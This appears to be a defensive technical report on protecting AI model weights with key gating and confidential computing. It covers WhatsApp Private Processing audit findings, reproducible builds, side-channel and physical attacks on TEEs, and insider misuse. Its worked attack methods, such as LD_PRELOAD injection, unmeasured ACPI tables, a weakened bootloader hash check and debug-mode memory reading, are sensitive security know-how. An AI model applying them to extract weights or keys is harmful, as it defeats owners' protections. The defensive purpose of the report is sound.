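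Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, EVOLVE, monitors the application itself. It checks each write to memory outside the program's temporary working area and jumps whose destination is decided while the program runs, then includes the result in the attestation. With it, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for one simple kind of model and 2.13 times as long for another. EVOLVE is meant to show that an answer came from the right model, so it doesn't check what a program reads, although reads matter most for theft. It also can't yet monitor work on a GPU.

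### Patching changes the measurement

The fix for the video flaw was to install vLLM 0.14.1 or later. Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its standards. On an ordinary server, an administrator could update the program and restart it. Under key gating, the update changes the guest's measurement, so the KMS would not release the key to the patched guest until somebody approved the new measurement. The owner has to build and test a new image, add its measurement to the reference values, and have the operator restart every guest from it.

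That work recurs often. The three vLLM flaws described here became public within five months and needed three different versions to fix, and vLLM is only one component of the image. Owners who get vLLM through another company may also wait longer for a fix. According to NVD's history for the video flaw, Red Hat added another of its affected products and references to new updates on 29 June, almost five months after publication. Owners can shorten the delay by rehearsing the approval process, but skipping the review would weaken the check that key gating depends on.

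The owner then has to remove the old image's measurement from the reference values. Otherwise, an attacker who controls a host could start the old image, let it pass attestation and break in through the now-public flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The attack works even if every server the owner knows about is running the patched version. Removing the measurement also gives the owner some control over patching on other people's machines, because an outdated guest can no longer get the key after a restart. But the owner can't safely remove it until the replacement works, and in the meantime both images can decrypt the weights.

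## What if the approved image is itself faulty or malicious?

A matching measurement doesn't show that the approved software is safe, and it covers only what the hardware or an earlier layer of software hashed. So an approved image may still have bugs that outsiders can exploit later, take instructions from files outside the measurement, or contain hostile code that somebody inserted before the owner approved it.

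Two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing give detailed evidence on both problems. The system runs AI models on users' messages, for example to summarise a group chat, and is meant to prevent even Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, from reading them. Its guests run on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and use NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode. The user's phone checks the guest's attestation, as the KMS does in key gating, and sends messages only if the measurement is in a log signed by Cloudflare, an outside company.

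Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for flaws before launch. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with access to the source code and to running guests. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. By the end of May, Meta had resolved 16 of them, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all low or informational. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, April 2026) gives lessons from the review for other developers.

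The consultants didn't attempt physical attacks or review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, and they looked at only part of the open-source software that served the model. They may well have missed flaws.

### Settings that the guest loaded after the measurement

A guest needs information that differs from server to server, such as network addresses and certificates. In Private Processing, the host supplied this information on a small virtual disk. The launch measurement didn't cover the disk, and the guest didn't properly check its contents.

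One file on the disk set environment variables, the named settings an operating system gives a program when it starts. Most are harmless, but on Linux the variable LD_PRELOAD names a library (a file of program code) to load before the program's own code runs. Anyone who can set that variable and supply the library can run their own code inside the program.

Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta engineer with access to the host could have used this. The guest copies every ".json" file in one particular folder on the disk, so the engineer puts a malicious library there and names it evil.json. Linux ignores the extension and will load the file as a library. The engineer then adds a line to the settings file that points LD_PRELOAD at evil.json.

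When the guest starts, the hardware measures the approved software. The guest then opens the disk, copies both files and starts a helper program that sends out logs. The malicious library loads into the helper with full administrator privileges and replaces the main service with an altered copy that writes users' messages to the logs. The launch measurement is still correct because the approved software did start. A phone that checked the attestation would have accepted this guest and sent it messages.

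Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables in the file. Each value can have at most 50 characters and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. The guest also copies files from an exact list instead of copying every file that matches a pattern. In the long term, the consultants recommended never using environment variables for data from outside the guest.

### Hardware tables that nobody measured

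When a computer starts, its operating system reads ACPI tables, a standard description of the hardware and how to use it. A virtual machine's hardware is simulated, so the host supplies the tables. The tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs to set up each device, and those programs can read and write memory. The tables weren't part of the guest's initial memory, so AMD's hardware didn't measure them.

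The consultants tested what a hostile host could do with this. They wrote a 176-byte table describing a fake device, with a set-up program that would write a recognisable number to a chosen address in the guest's memory. They gave the table to the host's virtual-machine software through an ordinary start-up option, started the guest and found the number at that address.

Memory encryption couldn't prevent this because the guest's own operating system performed the write. The test changed only one harmless value, but an attacker could choose an address that holds part of the operating system and change how the system behaves. Hess and colleagues conclude that the host could use such a table to run malicious code in the guest after a successful measurement.

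Meta replaced the guest's bootloader with one based on stage0, from Google's open-source Project Oak. The launch digest now includes a hash of the expected tables, and the bootloader checks the tables it receives against that hash. The check fails if the host adds a fake device.

In a simulation, the consultants used the virtual device that delivered the tables to copy data of their choice into the guest's memory. They rated this a separate, medium-severity problem. Meta responded by limiting the guest's kernel to a list of permitted input and output ports.

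### Checks that did not check enough

One program in the approved software compared model weights and prompts with their published hashes. When the consultants altered a file, this program printed an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway because Meta had not made it depend on the result. Meta has since fixed this, and the service now refuses to start if the check fails.

The guests also switched on the GPUs' confidential mode without verifying any attestation from them. A host could have connected a device that imitated a protected H100, recorded everything the guest sent and passed the work to a real GPU. Meta's guests now check these attestations before the main service starts.

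Another flaw concerned how Meta hashed a folder of files. The system hashed each file's contents, put those hashes in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed the result:

folder hash = Hash(Hash(first file), Hash(second file), ...)

The hash didn't cover the file names. Suppose a folder contains one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones. Someone could rename the long prompt "ignored" and give the short prompt the long one's old name. The contents would stay in the same order, so the hash wouldn't change, but the guest would now use the short prompt for long conversations. In a worse case, reviewers might disregard a hostile file because the guest never loads it, and an insider could later rename it so that the guest loads it as a model.

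Meta left this flaw unresolved, replying that these folders can't introduce code. At the time of the audit they could, because Meta stored models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file. Meta has since stopped using pickle. A model owner who puts hashes of the model files in the image should still include the file names.

### A spare way out

Meta also hired the security company NCC Group, which spent 115 person-days on a separate review in the first half of 2025. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report 21 findings in *Security and Privacy Assessment*. One of the most notable, in their view, is that the guest activated network interfaces it didn't need whenever the host provided them, which could have let private data out. Meta fixed this before the review ended.

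An extra network interface would help an attacker steal the messages only if they could already run code in the guest, perhaps through the LD_PRELOAD flaw. They could then send data out through the interface instead of hiding it in logs. This would matter even more for weights, because smuggling a terabyte out through logs would be slow and conspicuous, while a network interface is built to carry that much data.

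### What Meta's white paper says now

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated 20 October 2026) describes a stricter design, in which the guest has no ordinary network interfaces. Its traffic passes through a few controlled paths over VSOCK, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host.

The launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system checks the hash of the main file system, which contains a program that checks each application before starting it. Meta says it measures and logs every security-critical file that the guest loads from outside, and that the guest never loads code privately.

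The host still has to supply some files. One channel for them closes before the guest receives any user's request. Another stays open for updates, such as the list of images that phones should no longer accept, and the guest checks each file before using it. Meta acknowledges that any interface with the host could let an attacker influence the guest. For example, the host might change a file after the guest checks it but before the guest loads it.

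The applications now run in containers, which are isolated compartments inside the guest. An agent in the guest checks the containers and adds the results to the attestation, because the hardware doesn't measure them directly. In comments on an early proposal for this arrangement, Hess and colleagues warned that an application that escaped from its container could make the guest report false measurements. A KMS that relies on these measurements therefore depends on the guest's base software to report them correctly.

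The guest normally filters its logs, but Meta allows unrestricted logging from launch until the guest has created its encryption keys for talking to phones. A guest under key gating also requests its data key during start-up, when a faulty or malicious image could write the key to the log. A 32-byte key is 64 characters in hexadecimal, which fits on one line. To protect the key, the owner would have to change the design so that unrestricted logging ends before the guest requests the key.

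### Which findings carry over to weights?

Stealing Meta's weights was not the goal of either audit, so applying the findings to weights takes some inference. The roles also differ from those in key gating, where the model owner usually builds the image and distrusts the server's operator. In Private Processing, Meta owns the servers and models and builds the images, and the system is meant to protect users from Meta.

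Flaws that a hostile host could exploit apply almost unchanged to weights, because the operator controls the host. If our example guest accepted an unmeasured LD_PRELOAD setting, the operator's code could run inside the guest, wait for the data key and read the terabyte of weights. If the guest didn't verify the GPU, it might send the weights straight to the operator's recording device. Findings about hiding a user's identity from Meta don't apply to weights.

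| High-severity finding | After the fix review | Relevance to a model owner |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured environment variables | Resolved | The operator's code could read the data key and the weights |
| Unmeasured ACPI tables | Resolved | As above |
| No check of GPU attestation | Resolved | The guest could load weights onto an impostor device |
| Reusable attestations | Resolved | Applies if the KMS doesn't send a nonce |
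| Firmware version not verified | Resolved | Applies if the KMS believes what the firmware reports |
| Test logs accepted as genuine | Resolved | Applies if the KMS accepts test images |
| Attestation not tied to Meta's machines | Partly resolved | Applies to any KMS that accepts unknown machines |
| Images not reproducible | Partly resolved | Applies to the owner's builds and to anyone else's |

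Someone building their own KMS could easily repeat the firmware flaw. AMD's attestation includes the version of the security firmware, and WhatsApp's app checked that it met a minimum. Old firmware that an attacker had already broken could report a newer version. AMD also puts the version in the certificate for the chip's signing key, which the firmware can't forge, and the app now checks that the two versions match.

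If an attestation could be reused, an attacker would still need the guest's temporary private key to get the data key. But Trail of Bits points out that someone who broke into a guest once could steal both and keep using them indefinitely. The KMS prevents this by sending a fresh nonce each time.

Model weights need a stricter standard than the "eventual transparency" by which Hess and colleagues judged Private Processing. Under that standard, an image may contain malicious code as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. The risk of discovery can deter a company that depends on its users' trust, and discovery at least protects later messages. But finding the code a month later doesn't help a model owner whose weights have already been stolen.

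### An image that is hostile from the start

In the cases above, Meta approved a non-malicious image that relied on untrustworthy input. An attacker who can change the image before approval doesn't need such a flaw. The owner unknowingly approves the altered image, and every later check accepts it, as designed.

The audit includes an example of how small the change can be. At the time, somebody at Meta compiled the guest's bootloader by hand, and the build process fetched it from an internal storage folder. The bootloader checked the 32-byte hashes of the kernel and other start-up files. In Hess and colleagues' scenario, a developer replaces the bootloader with a version that compares only the first four bytes of each hash.

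This bootloader passes every normal test because genuine files still match. Its measurement is new, but the developer makes the swap during a legitimate update, when everyone expects a new measurement, so colleagues approve it and Meta publishes it in the log. The developer can then create a malicious start-up file whose hash has the right first four bytes. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can make trivial changes to the file until one version matches. Matching all 32 bytes this way would be infeasible. The malicious file gives the developer full control of a guest that still has the approved measurement.

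Outsiders can also get malicious code into an approved image by hacking the build system, the machines and tools that turn source code into an image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call it "an extremely fruitful target" because code added there ends up running where the weights are in plaintext. An attacker could also hack a developer's workstation, or hide malware in the template a company uses to create its build machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a talk at the 2016 Black Hat security conference about tools for building Intel enclaves. The build process downloaded these tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough control of the network could have substituted their own.

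The attacker may not need to approach the owner, because images contain a lot of other people's software and the attacker could put hostile code into a library that the image uses. Meta's guest, for instance, combined public Linux packages with Meta's own compiled programs. Hess and colleagues note that changing a single instruction in one of those programs could be enough to create a backdoor.

Who builds the image matters even when nobody has hacked anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the service provider builds it, the model owner can't be sure that it doesn't contain a function for revealing the weights. If the owner builds it, the provider and the customers can't be sure that it doesn't reveal the customers' data. A model owner who accepts a ready-made image from the operator relies for part of the weights' protection on the party that key gating is supposed to keep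 out. If an employee deliberately approves a bad image, the technical checks below help only if somebody else has to see the results.

### Checking what is in the image

The first step is to audit the source code, the human-readable form of the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend publishing the code or sharing it with everyone whose data the guest handles. An audit can find a function that leaks weights, or a settings file that the guest shouldn't trust. But reviewers can miss problems, and an audit doesn't show that the finished image was built from that source.

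Reproducible builds link an image to its source code. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source code, components and tools gets byte-for-byte identical output. Ordinary builds often differ because, for example, the compiler records the time or the build fetches a newer version of a library. Developers have to remove every such difference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three stages that must be reproducible: compiling the program, assembling the container and packaging the image for the protected environment. Google's cloud supports one tool for this, Bazel.

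Suppose the operator builds the image for our terabyte model and gives the owner the source code. The owner also builds the image, on separate machines, and calculates its expected measurement. If the two measurements match, the operator's image contains only what is in the source and the listed components. If they differ, the owner refuses to add the operator's measurement to the reference values. In the four-byte example, a second team that compiled the bootloader from the reviewed source would have got a measurement that didn't match the tampered version's.

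Matching builds don't show that the source is safe. Two honest builders who include the same malicious library will produce the same malicious image. The same happens if both use the same tampered-with compiler, which is a reason to get the tools from different places where possible. Matching builds would not have revealed the LD_PRELOAD flaw either, since it was a mistake in Meta's own configuration.

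When exact reproduction isn't possible, reviewers can compile the audited source and use binary analysis to compare the result with the program in the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest tools such as BinDiff, which matches up the functions in two compiled programs and shows where they differ. This takes more judgement than comparing two hashes, because different compiler settings can produce thousands of harmless differences, and a check that compares four bytes instead of 32 might appear among them as a single changed number.

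| Check | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source audit | Reviewers found no serious flaw in the source | Flaws they overlooked and anything added during the build |
| Reproducible build | The image matches its source and components | Bad code in the source, the components or shared tools |
| Binary comparison | Reviewers found no suspicious difference | Small changes that resemble a compiler's |

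An owner can also use an image that a third party has already built and checked. This saves work, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that somebody still has to confirm the third party's assurances are genuine and verifiable.

### Could anyone reproduce WhatsApp's images?

They couldn't, and Hess and colleagues rated this a high-severity finding. They also believed that, with the original build process, one Meta engineer could have inserted malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never discover.

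Meta responded by controlling its builds more tightly. It now compiles each program in the guest from source code under version control, or checks it against a recorded hash. It also introduced automatic builds that record where each program came from. These records make it much harder for an employee to swap a file unnoticed. But a recorded hash doesn't help if the program was already malicious when Meta recorded the hash, and outsiders have to trust that Meta's build system keeps accurate records.

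When the consultants checked the fixes, they found the images were "not yet fully reproducible". Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group similarly write that users must trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into the parts that aren't open source. They urge Meta to adopt open-source code and reproducible builds for everything.

In the October 2026 white paper, Meta promises to release the programs, but not the models or prompts, to eligible researchers. Meta lists restricted build environments, provenance records and review by several people as defenses against an attack on its build system, but doesn't list reproducible builds. *WhatsApp Private Processing*, Meta's page for outside researchers, says researchers can verify the build hash of a running guest. This confirms which build is running, but they then have to work out what it does from the compiled programs.

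Unlike Meta, a model owner doesn't have to convince the public, so the source code could stay secret. Two teams inside the company could build the same image on separate systems, and the KMS could accept a measurement only if both builds produce it. Hess and colleagues similarly recommended that Meta have both an engineer responsible for the change and a security specialist from another team approve each new measurement.

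Reproducible builds also make audits more useful over time. Meta releases a new base image about every week, and the Trail of Bits review took 12 engineer-weeks, so nobody could repeat it for each release. An audit of one image is weak evidence about the next unless each image can be shown to match its source code. Reproducible builds make that possible, so reviewers can concentrate on the lines that have changed since the last audit.

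## How much can an observer learn without entering the environment?

Researchers who watched protected guests from outside have recovered users' prompts, models' answers and some cryptographic keys. However, no one appears to have published a recovery of a large model's weights from a GPU trusted execution environment (TEE) this way. The nearest results involve small networks or, in one case, a single weight of a larger model.

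These attacks use side channels, which are signals that reveal data without the attacker reading it directly. The host can't read the guest's memory, but it manages that memory, controls when the guest runs, and shares the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) with the guest. The host can therefore often work out which parts of memory the guest has just used. If the guest's program looks up "yes" in one place and "no" in another, the host can tell which word the program was handling.

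### Prompts and answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. A program called a tokenizer converts a prompt into tokens by looking up each fragment in a table. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) showed that a hostile host can follow these lookups in an Intel TDX guest. The attacker controls the host's software but has no physical access to the machine and no help from inside the guest.

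The attack was tested on 500 one-sentence questions, each of which the guest processed only once. With Meta's Llama 3.2, the recovered text was 91.5% similar to the original on average, and the attack recovered 287 questions perfectly. With Google's Gemma 3, the figures were 94.2% and 316. In a separate test with invented customer profiles, the attacker recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of the prompts with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

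Both models had about 1 billion parameters and ran on the main processor, in a guest with a single core. A busy server would probably produce a noisier signal. But moving the model to a protected GPU wouldn't prevent the attack, because the tokenizer usually stays on the main processor. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and many private models are adapted from public ones and keep the public vocabulary.

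*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) recovered answers as well as prompts from a serving program that saves time by skipping the parts of the model that a given token doesn't activate. The weights the program reads therefore depend on the text, and the host can see which areas of memory it reads. The attacker runs their own copy of the model to find text that would produce the same pattern of memory reads.

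Jo and colleagues tested five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, running on Intel processors in a TDX guest. By watching 100 neurons in the first layer, they reconstructed the text almost perfectly for every model. The monitoring slowed the guest by 3.7% to 7.2%, so an operator might do it unnoticed. Running the whole model on GPUs, or running it without skipping any computation, would prevent this particular attack.

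Both attacks threaten customers' confidentiality much more than the owner's weights. Jo and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the weights, or at least those of the public model the owner started from.

### Cryptographic keys

Hornetz and colleagues also tested their tools on AES, the cipher that protects the weights in our example. The paper's abstract describes recovering "the secret key", but the experiment recovered only part of the key's first byte. It used an old implementation of AES in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. OpenSSL disables this implementation by default because it looks up tables at addresses that depend on the key, but researchers use it to compare attacks.

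Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) went further in *TDXploit*, recovering a complete AES key from a TDX guest after watching 8,986 encryptions. They too attacked a table-based version of AES. In another test, they recovered the secret behind one-time login codes after watching only one run. Intel had already strengthened TDX against attackers who pause a guest after every instruction, but Rauscher and colleagues found a way to predict and manipulate the new defense. They could then pause the guest after each instruction with over 99.99% accuracy, which was higher than before Intel added the defense.

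Neither study shows that a host can take the data key from a well-written loader. Modern processors have AES instructions that don't use lookup tables, so the pattern of memory accesses doesn't depend on the key. However, attestation wouldn't reveal that an approved loader used table-based AES instead.

An attacker with physical access has other options, such as placing a device on the memory bus. CyberInsider reports that researchers extracted secrets this way, including signing keys.

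### Architecture and weights

Jain and colleagues note that attackers can often infer a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) from memory traces or from input and output behaviour. They say that attacks that measure delays on shared connections reveal only such coarse properties. A thief would need the architecture to use stolen weights, but the architecture is much less valuable without the weights, and many private models use a published design anyway.

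The weights are harder to observe because a model normally reads all the weights in a layer in the same order, whatever their values, so the pattern of accesses reveals little about them. The successful attacks exploited exceptions to this or measured something other than the access pattern.

One exception involves activation functions, the simple formulas a network applies between layers. Some implementations use different memory depending on their input. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) exploited this to recover all the first-layer weights of a small network with under 1% error. The network ran in Intel SGX, an older technology that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine.

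In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) recovered weights from patterns in encrypted memory. On the AMD systems they studied, the host could read the ciphertext of the guest's memory. The same data at the same address produced the same ciphertext, so the host could see when a value repeated. Yuan and colleagues used these patterns to generate more than 8,000 sets of weights, which reached 77% to 97% accuracy on test data.

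Those weights performed the same task as the originals but weren't exact copies. Researchers also usually use test accuracy to score classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and are typically thousands of times smaller than our terabyte model. Hornetz and colleagues explain that Intel's TDX blocks this method by returning a fixed pattern when the host tries to read the guest's memory.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured the radio emission of NVIDIA GPUs without a TEE. In one experiment, they placed a probe directly above the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. This typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, and they had to choose the network's inputs. An attacker can't choose a language model's inputs as freely, because the model's first step converts each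 token into a fixed list of numbers.

In the other experiment, they placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090 gaming GPU, behind glass, while it ran Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices (tables of weights), assuming the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

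Horvath and colleagues call exploiting the emission at that distance "not yet practical". They estimate that without the seven known weights, an attacker would have to consider up to 2<sup>44</sup> (about 18 trillion) possibilities for each weight. The attacker would also need more control over the inputs than a language model normally allows. A TEE wouldn't stop the emission, because the GPU still calculates with plaintext, but metal shielding would prevent an attacker from picking it up at a distance.

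| Study | Target | Attacker's position | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornetz and colleagues | Intel TDX guest, 1-billion-parameter models | Controls the host | Prompts and part of one byte of an AES key |
| Jo and colleagues | Intel TDX guest, 7- to 8-billion-parameter models | Controls the host and has the original model's weights | Prompts and answers |
| Rauscher and colleagues | Intel TDX guest | Controls the host | A full AES key and login secrets |
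| *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* | Intel SGX, small network | Controls the operating system | First-layer weights |
| Yuan and colleagues | AMD guest, various networks | Reads encrypted memory | Substitute weights |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano without a TEE, two-layer network | Probe above the chip | All 288 first-layer weights |
| Horvath and colleagues | RTX 4090 without a TEE, 1-billion-parameter model | Antenna one metre away | Strong clues to single weights |

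The lack of a successful attack on a GPU TEE is only moderately reassuring. NVIDIA's protection is hard to study because the company publishes little about how it works, and Jo and colleagues leave GPU TEEs to future work. But there is a better reason to think large models are hard to steal through side channels.

### 250 years or a quarter of a second

Side channels are usually slow relative to the size of a large model. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so if a side channel leaked 1,000 bits of the weights every second without errors, an attacker would need about 250 years to get the whole model. At the same rate, leaking a 256-bit data key would take about a quarter of a second.

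| Leak rate | One terabyte of weights | 256-bit data key |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits per second | About 250 years | 0.26 seconds |
| 1 million bits per second | 93 days | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 1 billion bits per second | 2.2 hours | 0.26 microseconds |

The published attacks suggest that 1,000 bits per second is a reasonable rate for a good software attack. Suppose one of Hornetz and colleagues' questions had 12 tokens. Each token from Llama's vocabulary carries about 17 bits, so the question carried about 200 bits. The guest took 62 milliseconds on average to tokenize a question under observation, which gives around 3,300 bits per second. The same calculation for Gemma gives around 600 bits per second. These rates are for text, and nobody has shown that weights leak nearly as fast.

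An attacker could shorten the 250 years by watching many servers at once, since they all hold the same weights. An operator with 1,000 servers could in theory collect a different part of the model from each and finish in about three months. This would still require a side channel that leaks weights and works reliably on every server.

Some owners also have much less than a terabyte to protect. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights called a LoRA adapter. Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief would need only the adapter. At 1,000 bits per second, a 100-megabyte adapter would take about nine days to steal, so size doesn't protect these owners nearly as well.

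If a model is large and secret, the data key is the more likely target. An attacker can use it only with the encrypted weights, but the operator usually has those already, and an outsider might find them in a less well-protected backup.

The guest also uses the key 62.5 billion times to decrypt a terabyte, because AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. Rauscher and colleagues needed fewer than 9,000 block operations to recover a key from a vulnerable version of AES. If the loader had a similar weakness, loading the weights once would give the operator far more observations than necessary.

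### Erasing the data key

The guest doesn't need the data key after decrypting the weights. If the loader erases the key then, an observer in our example has about 15 minutes to capture it, instead of the four weeks the server runs. Erasing the key takes almost no effort, so owners should do it.

The loader has to erase both the key and the longer set of working keys that AES software expands it into, because an attacker can calculate the original key from the working keys. Other copies may remain in the memory used for network messages. Compilers can also remove an instruction to overwrite the key, because the program never reads that memory again.

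The guest should also erase its temporary private key. The host relayed the encrypted message containing the data key and may have kept a copy. If the private key later leaked, the operator could decrypt that message and get the data key, even though the loader had erased its own copy.

Erasure doesn't help while the weights are loading, and the operator controls how often that happens. They could restart the guest every hour, which would make it request the key and decrypt the weights again. The KMS would release the key because the guest is legitimate. The owner can limit this by capping the number of key releases per day and investigating unexplained restarts.

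The owner can also encrypt the weights with a different data key for each site. A key leaked at one site then couldn't decrypt a file stolen from another. An operator who had both the file and the key for the same site could still decrypt the weights.

### Who is responsible for side channels?

Processor manufacturers mostly leave defending against side-channel attacks to software developers. Intel says in *TDXRay* (2026), an April security notice, that developers can mitigate this type of attack in software inside the TEE by following its guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), a May notice, classifies the techniques as known, documented and outside the threat model for SEV-SNP. AMD advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data, and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets where appropriate.

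Hornetz and colleagues tested only Intel's processors, and their specific techniques rely on Intel features. They say Intel's threat model excludes side channels of this kind, which leaves the problem to developers who lack practical tools for finding leaks. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) write on their project page that in November 2025 they notified Intel and several companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

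Their own experiments partly support Intel's position. They built a replacement for the tokenizer's table that produces the same pattern of memory accesses for every lookup. It was between 52 and 369 times slower than the ordinary table, but a lookup still took only microseconds, much less time than running the model. However, they think removing the cache side channels completely would require changes to the processor.

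A model owner can follow the advice more easily for the data key than for everything else. Only a small part of the image handles the key, so reviewers can check that this part uses constant-time cryptography. Applying the same standard to a whole inference engine would take far more work, and new features could introduce leaks, as skipping inactive neurons did.

### Flaws in the isolation firmware

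The size argument assumes that the isolation works and leaks only a little information. A flaw in the isolation could let the host read everything.

On Intel's processors, much of the isolation depends on the TDX Module, an Intel-signed program that controls how the host interacts with guests. Google examined version 1.5 with Intel's help in mid-2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that would let a hostile host fully compromise a guest, and four others that could leak the TDX Module's confidential memory.

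The most serious flaw would let the operator take the weights directly from the guest and its GPUs, without needing a side channel or a bug in the image's software.

Version 1.5 of the module added live migration, which moves a running guest from one server to another, and support for virtual machines inside a guest. These features are useful to cloud companies, but they helped make the module 34,862 lines longer than version 1.0, and every guest's owner has to trust the added code. Earlier reviews that Google and Microsoft each did with Intel also found vulnerabilities, so it would be surprising if the latest review had found all the rest. That review also didn't cover attacks that reveal a guest's memory access patterns.

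Intel says it has fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The fixes protect an owner only if the server has the new module. The KMS can check this from the security versions in the attestation.

### Tapping the connections

Physical capture also avoids the size problem, because the connections inside a server are fast. In Jain and colleagues' test machine, the PCIe connection between the main processor and the GPU could carry 32 gigabytes per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in about half a minute.

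According to Jain and colleagues, *Hermes Attack* (2020) reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording PCIe traffic with a device on the connection, without running any software on the victim's machine. The attack relied on the traffic being unencrypted and following a predictable order.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts that traffic on the H100, so the same device should record only ciphertext. But anyone who recorded the encrypted weights as they were loaded could decrypt them later if the session keys leaked. The software that handles session keys therefore needs the same protection against side channels as the software that handles the data key.

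The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) isn't encrypted. Jain and colleagues warn that someone who physically probes the chip or bypasses its access controls could read the weights there, even with confidential mode on. They don't demonstrate such an attack on a protected GPU.

Jain and colleagues demonstrate a software attack on unprotected GPUs that builds on TunnelS, earlier work in which an attacker used a modified driver on another machine to copy a GPU's memory while the PCIe connection was idle. They reconstructed models of up to 11 gigabytes from such copies in about eight hours. NVIDIA's access controls should prevent the copying when confidential mode is on.

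### Scrambling the layout

CloakLM, the defense Jain and colleagues propose, makes a raw copy of GPU memory harder to use by breaking up the orderly layout in which serving software normally stores the weights. It loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents around the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pieces. The serving software keeps a map of the pieces and runs the model as usual. CloakLM can also fill the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow anyone copying data over it.

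CloakLM was tested on L40S GPUs with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. It reduced the share of measured address ranges backed by contiguous physical memory from over 90% to below 3%. The attack that had reconstructed 11 gigabytes could no longer reconstruct even a 64-megabyte model in the same time. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

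The CloakLM paper tests its defense against an emulation of the Hermes attack, because the researchers didn't have the hardware to capture PCIe traffic. The target was a small network that chooses between two categories. Without CloakLM, the emulated attack reconstructed the network exactly. With CloakLM's scrambling, the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

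Scrambling at start-up or only occasionally had no measurable effect on the running model's speed. Each scramble took 1.5 to 3 seconds. The meaningless traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. If that rate held in our example, each GPU would need a little over two extra minutes to load its 125 gigabytes.

Jain and colleagues describe CloakLM's aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights are still in plaintext, and CloakLM doesn't protect against anyone who can read the map or who has taken over the operating system, hypervisor or firmware that the serving software relies on. Because CloakLM assumes a trustworthy host and key gating assumes a hostile one, an owner would have to run CloakLM inside a confidential guest, where the TEE would keep the map from the host.

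The tests also show only that CloakLM defeats attacks designed for an orderly layout. A thief who knew about the scrambling could look for clues in the pieces. For example, if the owner had adapted a public model, most of the weights might still be close to the originals, and the thief could match each piece to the corresponding part of the public model. This wouldn't work on a model trained from scratch, but because the weights don't change, a thief with a complete copy of the memory could keep trying for years to put the pieces in order.

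## What can an authorised insider still do?

Key gating does little to stop the people who run it. Someone who sets the conditions for release, approves images or manages the KMS may be able to get the weights by misusing permissions they already have.

What each insider can do depends on which step of the release they control.

| Insider's power | How they could misuse it | Would the attestation look normal? |
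|---|---|---|
| Edit the release policy | Allow their own account or machine to get the data key | Yes, and the thief may not need one |
| Approve reference values | Approve an image that copies the weights out | Yes, the hostile image matches the list |
| Build or sign images | Add hostile code before somebody else approves the image | Yes |
| Administer the KMS | Unwrap the data key directly or switch off a check | Yes, and the thief may not need one |
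| Operate the running guest | Log in, if the image allows it, and copy the weights | Yes, the launch measurement stays the same |
| Work for the cloud provider | Tamper with the servers or reach a KMS that the provider hosts | Usually |

The attestation looks normal because it only describes the software that one machine started. An insider can change how the key management service (KMS) responds to it, or get the key without starting a guest.

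Suppose an approver adds the measurement of a second image, identical to the real one except for a program that sends the weights to an outside address. Every later check then accepts this image, and the guest gets the data key. An image builder can do the same but must first get the code past an approver, as in the four-byte example from the WhatsApp audit.

A policy editor can also remove a condition, which may look less suspicious than adding one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can monitor a guest running in debug mode. The editor could delete the rule that rejects such guests, perhaps describing the change as a temporary fix for a faulty server. An accomplice on the host could then start the approved image in debug mode and read its memory. The attestation would still show that debug mode was on, but the KMS would no longer check for it.

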